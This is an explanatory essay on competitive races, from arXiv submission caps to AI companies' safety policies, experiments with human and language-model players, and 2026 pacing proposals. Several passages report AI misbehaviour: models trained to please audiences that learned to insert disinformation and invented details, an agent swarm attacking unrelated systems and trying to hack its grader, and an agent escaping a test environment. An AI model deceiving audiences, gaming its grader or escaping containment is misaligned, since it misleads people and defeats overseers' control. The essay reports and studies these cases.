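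September submissions to arXiv roughly doubled from 9,869 in 2016 to 20,569 in 2024, then roughly doubled again to 40,363 in 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests, nearly a third as many as in all of 2023. arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and of authors who split one study into several papers. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors submit many poor papers and take up much of the moderators' time. As a result, other people's papers can wait days or weeks.

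Universities and funders often count papers, so researchers with more of them have an advantage. When AI makes papers easier to write, each researcher gains by writing more, but readers have no more time than before and universities have no more jobs. Some of the extra papers contain good work that would otherwise have gone unwritten. Nobody has worked out what share of the extra papers is waste, so although the burden on moderators has been measured, there is no total cost to compare with the $5 billion in trading.

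In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv submissions rose 4.4% from September to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had already grown by an average of about 3.7% a month over the previous year, from about 26,000 in September 2025. They also tend to peak in spring and autumn, according to an arXiv post quoted by Price (2018) in *Preprints*. In 2024, with no such cap, they rose by more than 15% between September and October. The cap may therefore have prevented a larger increase, but one month under the new rule and one earlier autumn are too little evidence to tell whether it worked.

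The cap is also easy to get round, because it applies to whoever submits a paper and not to all its authors. Members of a large team can take turns submitting, as the astrophysics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. The cap also does little about people who submit only once or twice. Paul Ginsparg, who founded arXiv, told Singh (2025) that the surge came mainly from new submitters rather than established researchers. He and Dietterich could both be right, if newcomers account for most of the growth and a few prolific authors for much of the moderators' trouble. In that case the cap could shorten the queue for everyone else even while total submissions kept rising, and waiting times would be a better test of the cap than monthly submissions.

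arXiv had already tried other rules. In October 2025 it stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had peer-reviewed them. In January 2026 it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and in May it announced one-year bans for people who submitted careless AI-written work. Submissions still grew by more than half in the year to September. They might have grown faster without the rules, but none of these changed what a longer list of papers does for a career.

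Avasthi (2026) objects that the cap ties the pace of science to the hours that volunteers can spare. A researcher who uses AI to run analyses overnight may have three good results in a month but can submit only two papers, including any that are rejected. The cap therefore restricts productive researchers as well as careless ones. But without a cap the volunteers' hours are still limited, and whoever submits most uses most of them. Employers could reduce the pressure to publish without limiting anyone's research. The UK's 2021 assessment of its universities required an average of only 2.5 pieces of work per full-time researcher over several years, so a long list of minor papers added nothing to a university's score.

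### Who can change the rules

In each case, the trap comes from combining a technology with a rule. Serving orders first come, first served did little harm when traders were people, because nobody could act on a microsecond's advantage. Counting papers was a tolerable way to compare researchers when a paper took months to write. Computers and AI removed the limits that had kept these rules workable. People can restore a limit by changing the rule, without giving up the technology. For example, the same trading computers would gain little from being faster if the market processed orders in batches.

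The organisations that could change the rules have different incentives to do so. arXiv has to process a flood of weak papers and gains nothing from them, and it has repeatedly changed its rules. Exchanges sell speed to traders, and social media companies sell advertisers the attention of users who might prefer that everyone left the platform. Both can keep earning from the competition even if the participants would like it to end, so change in these industries is more likely to come from a regulator or a legislature.

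In trading and social media, national governments already have the power to act. A financial regulator can require every stock exchange in its country to process orders in batches, whereas Japan's shoguns could not make Commodore Perry disarm. Where the rules have stayed the same, the interests of those who profit from the race explain more than competition alone. It is less clear how well new rules would work, because the case for batches still rests mainly on theory and arXiv's cap has only one month of published results.

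## Experiments and simulations of AI races

Experimenters can build a small race, choose its rewards and watch what the players do. They can then rerun it with different rewards, which nobody can do with a real stock market or naval race. In different experiments, the players have been members of the public, language models, or policy experts acting as governments and companies.

### Two companies and a £2 prize

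In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up strangers online as rival technology companies. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points in that round. Two Safe players earned 1 point each and two Unsafe players earned 2 each, but if only one player chose Unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. Each race lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and every later round, so players didn't know which round would be the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

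Only a winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in three rounds out of nine had a 20% chance of losing everything. Losers kept their small earnings from each round, however often they had chosen Unsafe.

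The average race under these rules lasts nine rounds. The table shows what a player could expect to earn in a race of that length, and how often the 338 people in the main analysis chose Unsafe from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Points if both are always Safe | Points if both are always Unsafe | Points for always Unsafe against always Safe | Unsafe choices people made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
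| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 56.4% |

When the maximum chance of a setback was 10%, the players faced no dilemma, since two who were always Unsafe would earn slightly more than two who were always Safe. At 60% and 90%, a pair lost heavily by always being Unsafe, yet people chose Unsafe more than half the time. One reason may be that a player can gain a lot from a few Unsafe choices. Against a rival who is always Safe, a single Unsafe choice in nine rounds wins the whole prize, and even with a 90% maximum it brings only a 10% chance of a setback. Playing this way is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for staying Safe throughout.

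Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two predictions, that people would be safer at 90% than at 60% and that their taste for risk, measured with a choice of gambles, would affect how they played. Neither prediction held. The researchers added the 10% group after seeing the first results. It was less safe than the others, but 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% of the 60% group. An analysis that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and the links between paired players' choices found no clear difference.

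The rival's behaviour seemed to matter more. When a race was level and a player had just chosen Safe, seeing the rival choose Unsafe nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next. But Fernández Domingos and Han looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed. The kind of analysis they had registered allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout. With that analysis, the odds rose by only about a third, which could be due to chance.

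The paper's title refers to falling behind, but the evidence for that effect is weaker still. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those further behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but this was barely significant, and only in an analysis that accounted for how each player had started. After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, the estimates point the other way, with those in the lead more likely to choose it again.

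The experiment also lacks a control group of people developing the same technology alone for the same prize. People in such a group might have taken just as many risks, so the experiment can't show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven language models through the same game, each playing against a copy of itself. In the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, while three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The figure for people was 56%. For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also give rates over whole races at each level of risk, from ten races per figure:

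| Maximum risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 83.8% | 57.7% | 12.3% |
| 60% | 80.1% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 49.6% | 15.1% |
| 90% | 69.9% | 53.9% | 62.6% | 56.7% | 14.5% |

Claude Opus 5 responded to risk more sharply than any of these. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, which is closer than people's choices were to what the rules reward.

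People also differed from each other much more than copies of a model did. Pham and colleagues used software to sort the opening rounds of each race into common patterns, and it found eleven. People showed all eleven patterns, while every Claude Opus 5 player showed one of just two. If many real companies took advice from the same model, they might all speed up or all hold back.

Players with similar averages can also behave differently. GPT-5.4-nano was Unsafe about as often as people were, but its rival's last move did little to predict its next one. For people, the rival's last move was the most useful of the five predictors Pham and colleagues tried. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in this respect, although it was Unsafe less than half as often.

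A sentence in the instructions could outweigh all of this. Pham and colleagues told some models how much appetite for risk the executive they were playing had, on a six-step scale. Moving from the lowest step to the highest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. So these models were highly controllable, but their caution depended on what the operator asked for, and a company that felt pressure from rivals would be writing the instructions.

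It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small older model, Qwen2.5-7B, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules 97% of the time, but worked out the state of the race after another round only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17% of the time. They also replaced the words "Safe" and "Unsafe" with the letters P and Q and told different stories around the same game. The stories changed the model's choices when P meant Safe but had no effect when Q meant Safe. A model like this may be responding more to wording than to incentives.

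Pham and colleagues also ran 180 races among three, four or five companies, using two of the models. GPT-5-nano was Unsafe 16.2% of the time with three companies, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five. GPT-5.4-nano was Unsafe 83.7%, 87.0% and 84.0% of the time. Mathematical models of AI races mostly predict more danger with more competitors, but these races are a poor test of that prediction because the rewards also changed with the number of companies. When every company was Safe, each earned a third of a point per round in a race of three and lost a fifth of a point in a race of five.

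In these larger races, GPT-5-nano companies in last place chose Unsafe 33% of the time and leaders only 20%, which fits the idea that falling behind makes players reckless. When the instructions described an executive who liked risk, leaders chose Unsafe more often (63%) than companies in last place (50%). This is probably because Unsafe choices move a company forward faster, so companies that take risks tend to end up in front, rather than because leading made them take more risks. The same problem makes it hard to tell from the human races how being ahead or behind changes behaviour.

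### Training models to win customers, votes and attention

In these races the word "Unsafe" was on the screen. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a less obvious danger, that a model trained only to please an audience might learn to mislead it. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, as follows:

1. The model reads a real product description, a politician's biography or a news article. It writes two sales pitches, campaign statements or social media posts about it, with some reasoning before each.
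2. Twenty simulated people comment on the two messages and choose one. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini plays them all, using a different personal profile for each.
3. El and Zou train the model to produce the majority's favourite, along with the reasoning that led to it, and throw the other message away.
4. In a second version of the training, the model also learns to predict the audience's comments.

They used 1,024 products, politicians or articles for training and another 1,024 to compare the trained model with the original. A larger model, GPT-4o, then checked the messages for falsehoods and other harms. With the second version of the training, the results were:

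| Market | Model | Gain over the original model | Type of harm | Share of messages before training | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
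| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

A gain of 5.9 points means the audience preferred the trained model's message 55.9% of the time, where 50% would be a tie. The harms were often small made-up details. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description did not mention silicone. Another gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article reported at least 78.

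El and Zou's summary makes the tradeoff between competitive gains and honesty look simpler than it was. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different versions of the training, and its election figures come from different models. The 14% rise is for Llama, which went from 2.3% to 2.6% of pitches, or about three more in 1,024. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two of those checks it flagged the same share before and after training. The largest figure, a 189% rise in disinformation on social media, is for Qwen, while Llama's disinformation fell on the same task.

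The rise in populist language is more convincing. In the same election test, the share of statements containing it rose from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama and from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen. It also rose for both models when El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income. With that audience, election disinformation did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. The behaviour a model learns therefore depends a good deal on the audience it is trained to please.

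Real people seem to share some of the simulated audience's tastes. El and Zou showed participants pairs of sales pitches from Llama, one written before training and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. Participants chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). But they didn't have to spend money or live with the product. A real customer who finds that a case advertised as silicone is plastic can return it and leave a bad review, and a real reader may already know how many people died in a bombing. El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims, which could reduce the harm. They add that simulated people may prefer writing similar to their own.

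The two messages in each training round came from the same model, so no rival company was involved. A monopoly that wanted to sell more could train its model the same way. The experiment shows what can happen when somebody rewards a model only for winning people over, and competition is just one reason to do that.

El and Zou's experiment also complicates the idea of an obedient machine, because they told the models to stay truthful but then trained them on whatever messages the audience liked, including untruthful ones. A company that did this might say it had lost control of its model, though the model would be doing what the company had rewarded.

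Developers can refuse to take part in such training. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election material through OpenAI's service, the company's safeguards rejected the job. The researchers found no similar barrier for sales or social media.

### Experts playing governments and companies

Role-playing exercises lack exact payoffs but offer more realistic choices. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and technology companies as AI advances over several simulated years. They can invest, spy, regulate and negotiate. By 2024 the game's facilitators had overseen 43 games in four years. They saw players of every kind try to collect researchers, computing power and data. US companies and US leaders often clashed over autonomous weapons but still reached agreements on policy or resources. Breakdowns in chip supply slowed AI without stopping it, and made relations less stable.

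The facilitators found races destabilising and thought good outcomes depended heavily on international cooperation. Players made international agreements, but these often came under strain, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game. These are the facilitators' impressions, so they can't reliably show how often games turned into races or establish what made players cooperate. The facilitators also designed the crises and decided what happened next, so a game in which disaster leads to cooperation partly reflects their own view of the world.

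The research organisation RAND has run exercises in which participants advise a simulated US government. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format, a mock meeting of the National Security Council's most senior committee, which RAND ran four times for a scenario called "Robot Insurgency". Another *Infinite Potential* report covers a scenario closer to a race, in which China has announced a huge AI programme and an American company is asking the government for support. Participants often recommended investing capital. But they also realised they had to judge whether China's timetable and the company's technical claims were believable, and they wanted the government to get better at this. British ministers had the same difficulty judging Germany's shipbuilding in 1909.

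European exercises on AI safety and cyberattacks suggest that cooperation has to begin before it is urgent. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* reports that the crisis required international cooperation, but negotiations moved too slowly to help. Governments that relied on the developer's own account of its model could not confidently judge the danger. The players were responding to an emergency, not competing in a race, so slow negotiation was enough to make cooperation fail even without much rivalry.

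The outcome of a simulated AI race can depend on which country leads the effort to slow down. In one tabletop game about advanced AI, the United States was unusually worried and competent. It led an international pause, and the human side won easily. In a similar game with China in that role, the AI systems won easily, because China had much less leverage over the other players. One run of each game proves little, but the results suggest that the effect of a government's restraint depends on how much power it has over everyone else.

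### How the rules shape the result

The rules of an experiment can determine its result before anyone plays. In Fernández Domingos and Han's game, a setback hurts only the winner, so at high risk a player can score more by losing. Suppose the maximum risk is 90% and the rival always plays Unsafe. A player who also always plays Unsafe ties and expects 6.8 points. One who starts with Safe and then copies the rival finishes half a step behind, avoids any setback and keeps 16.6 points. If an AI disaster also destroyed the companies in second place, as many of the mathematical models assume, finishing behind would not protect them. The game also leaves out the public, who might suffer most.

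The £2 prize is a more familiar weakness. Small sums may make people careless, but executives who stand to lose their company could be more cautious or more desperate. Strangers who meet for one race also have little reason to protect a reputation, whereas AI companies hire each other's staff, buy from the same chip makers and expect to compete again next year. Those ties could support trust or create lasting grievances.

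Researchers could test several of these points cheaply. They could give some players a rival and others only a deadline, with the same prize and risk, to measure the effect of competition itself. They could also let pairs meet repeatedly and sign an agreement with a penalty for breaking it. If most players signed and then stayed Safe, their earlier Unsafe choices would look like a coordination failure. If they refused to sign, they more likely thought they could win.

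## How AI companies have behaved under competition

The players in those experiments competed with strangers for £2, while the companies that build the most advanced AI have billions of dollars at stake. Some of these companies have published policies on how careful they will be and what they will do if a rival is less careful. They have revised these policies several times, and the revisions show which promises lasted.

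### Promises about careless rivals

OpenAI made a generous promise in its 2018 charter, when it was still a small nonprofit. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI wrote, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger, it said, might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Joining the leader would remove the reason to race. But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is safety-conscious and how close it is, so outsiders can hardly tell whether it has kept the promise. By September 2026 its main rival was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded with an emphasis on safety. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thought Anthropic was winning the race, but OpenAI went on competing with it.

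Anthropic's promise was easier to check. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 sorted models into levels by how dangerous their abilities were and required stronger safeguards at higher levels. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It expected to loosen these rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was close.

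The October 2024 version had a wider exception. If any other developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, because "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". A firm in the two-firm game reasons the same way when its rival will be Fast regardless and its own caution can't reduce the danger.

OpenAI adopted a similar exception in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy on what safeguards dangerous models need. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. An exception with these conditions is better than quietly ignoring the policy. But if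 several companies have such a clause, the least careful one can lower the standard for all of them.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. Version 3 of its policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if one careful company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models. The company still promised to delay a model if it thought it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular public reports on risk.

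Besides competition, Anthropic said it changed its policy because tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold and because governments had been slow to act. It had applied the old policy when doing so was manageable. In May 2025 it gave Claude Opus 4 the stricter safeguards before it was sure the model needed them, although days earlier it had changed the rules so that its security no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders.

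From 2018 to early 2026, both companies weakened their promises to act even if rivals did not, and both cited their rivals' behaviour as a reason. This is fairly good evidence that competition erodes commitments, but it is hard to say how much safety was lost. Anthropic might never have paused for long under the old policy, and if so, the new policy is just a more honest description of what the company would have done anyway.

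### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that the commercial race would make it increasingly hard for companies to work on the risk of AI acting against people's wishes, and that the only solution was legislation. Yet he called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if one company didn't build it, others would build it nearly as fast, and that if all the democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries would keep going. He thought powerful AI had probably been inevitable since the invention of the transistor. His argument combines Heilbroner's idea that inventions come in a fixed order with Dafoe's idea about competition. Amodei did think democracies could slow down slightly to be more careful if restrictions on chip exports gave them a lead.

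In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that 1,171 people have signed. They thought AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than anyone could understand or control. They wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

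The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and a smaller company, Thinking Machines. Because people who run research at rival companies all described the same trap, the description is harder to dismiss as one company's excuse. But signing did not commit them to anything. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", and that included the signatories' employers.

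In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called on companies to improve their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet.

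He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. By 2026 he thought an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, ongoing access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
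2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic promised only the first step on its own. Evaluators inside a company don't slow it down, but they let others see whether it is slowing down. In models of pacing, that visibility can determine whether rivals slow down too. The second step is harder for companies to take by themselves, because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product can break competition law. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination would need government support.

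Leaders of three rival companies endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote that "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought the direction was right but the details needed work. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed (Parekh, 2026, in the newsletter post *AI*). David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that suited them.

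Amodei's position had changed less than the two essays suggest. In September he still thought that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, but he had changed his view of the danger and of how much could be done with the time gained. If his account is accurate, he responded as the firms do in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a high enough risk makes pacing worthwhile. But the September essay appeared 52 days before the midterm elections, when members of Congress were demanding action on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced systems. A company that expected new rules had a reason to propose some first.

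### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the term he prefers for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Amodei, Musk, Huang, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They agreed that companies developing frontier models should have four layers of control:

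1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks.
2. An internal team that checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the people doing all this and receives their reports.

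The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the text, laws might eventually make sense.

None of the four commitments limits speed. A company could meet them all while developing more capable models as fast as possible, unless the auditors found something that made the board step in. The third layer resembles Amodei's first step, although an auditor who visits occasionally would see less than one with an employee's access. His second step is missing, apart from the companies' agreement to meet regularly to set standards. Those meetings could matter more than the audits because they give competitors a place to discuss common limits with the government's approval.

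According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". On the day he signed it, OpenAI announced products meant to make AI more capable and independent. It was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors. In a leaked prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic described a path to a value of over $2 trillion and warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman had already put off OpenAI's listing, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

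### A proposal for measuring the limit

Companies that want to agree on a limit need something to measure. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. A language model first learns by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. It reads the text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives a probability to each token that could come next. If pᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over N tokens

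loss = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. If that probability rises to one third, its perplexity falls to 3. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would promise not to go below a certain perplexity until it could understand and monitor its models' behaviour well enough.

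Pachocki also published OpenAI's scores, although he expected this to give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand". In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) pointed out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores although they were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from later stages of training. Pretraining then improved a great deal between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2, and an unreleased OpenAI model was better still.

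He also warned that scores from different companies are hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it a log probability of −2,000. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250, the first has a loss of 2.0 and a perplexity of 7.4, while the second has a loss of 1.6 and a perplexity of 5.0. Measuring the loss per character would solve this problem, but the score also depends on the text a model has learned from and the text the company tests it on.

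On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. But Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if one didn't. Altman and Brockman still regarded competition as useful for driving progress and helping prevent a concentration of power.

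Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's pretraining losses and offered to work on shared measures, but he had three objections to a limit based on loss alone.

One problem with a limit on loss is that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks such as solving problems and writing code. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's reply to the idea of an AI speed limit, gives figures that show this. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

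Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily avoid the limit by changing its training so that its loss looked worse without making the model weaker. His third is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. The naval treaties on battleships had a similar weakness. Kaplan wants companies to also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

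These objections seem right, and OpenAI had itself suggested using other measurements alongside loss. The published figures don't show which company a limit on loss would slow more, so they don't establish that each company favours a measure that suits it. Both companies also published information that AI companies rarely share. Pachocki published first, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to do the same, and Kaplan did so within days. The companies have begun to cooperate on measurement, which demands less of them than cooperating on speed would.

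### What the companies did after September

In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei described several steps Anthropic had taken that could slow it down. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January to improve its security and safeguards. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. Parekh adds that dozens of technical staff had moved from work on capabilities to safety and security, and that over 100 more were following. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

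Other decisions in the same months point the other way:

| When, in 2026 | Company | What it did | Likely effect on speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | OpenAI | Paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a test environment | Slower for an unstated period | Constantin |
| Late September | OpenAI | Sought at least $30 billion from investors | Faster later | Basu |
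| 12 October | Meta | Introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | No sign of slowing | Meta's announcement |
| November | Anthropic | Raised money in a record-breaking stock market debut | Faster later | The Straits Times |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | Released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No sign of slowing | OpenAI's announcement |
| November | Anthropic | Put off pretraining its next model | Slower by at least six weeks | The Straits Times |

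Test scores don't show a slowdown either. On ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations, the best models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard version, according to Mowshowitz's reviews of the two models. METR evaluators assessed Anthropic in the autumn. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of those who took part judged that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks. The Straits Times attributes this speed to help from AI.

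It is too early for test scores or spending figures to show much. Training a frontier model takes months, so companies had probably started work on the models they released in November before Amodei's first essay. The Next Web reported that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, but that quarter ended on 30 September. The releases and scores so far show that the companies continued what they were already doing. Models that start training after September will be a better test, but few if any are on sale.

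### Fourteen days

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety staff could still use it during that time. This was the company's first limit on recursive self-improvement, and the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone.

The actual delay would be shorter than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. Suppose research would go 50% faster with the new model. In 14 days with the old model, researchers would do work that would take about 9.3 days with the new one, so the wait would set the company back by less than five days. A wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back by 20 to 30 days.

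Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. In this example, six waits would delay Anthropic by about four weeks, or by 12 weeks if research stopped completely during each wait. Häggström had compared the race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and had read Amodei's first essay as a proposal to slow to 50 km/h. After the second essay he changed that figure to 85 km/h, and he still thinks the driver needs to stop.

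He is right that the promise is small compared with the dangers Amodei describes. Still, it gives the company some time to find problems before a new model influences the next one, and Amodei said the period might get longer. But according to Parekh, he calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. Given what happened to the pledge to pause, it would be unwise to rely on those steps if a rival pulled ahead.

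### Shareholders

The Straits Times saw the gap between 14 days and 60 as a sign of pressure from investors as well as rivals. Anthropic had tried to limit pressure from investors before it sold shares to the public. Fortune described the arrangement in October in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company they own, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which they can do without losing that vote. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days.

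Ordinary shareholders therefore can't replace the directors or force a merger if a delay costs them money. They can still sell their shares, which could lower the price. A lower price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money for computing power, and would make the company less attractive to staff who are paid partly in stock. So far investors don't seem to have minded the delay much. The shares rose about 8% on the morning Amodei announced it, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

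Anthropic's trust does not reduce the pressure from rivals or customers. It already existed in February 2026, when Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause. The founders had no public shareholders to answer to and still thought that pausing while rivals continued would be a mistake. The trust protects the founders' judgement, which helps only if that judgement is good, and it leaves outsiders with little power to correct them if they become too optimistic about their own safety work.

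### Trapped, self-interested or starting to cooperate

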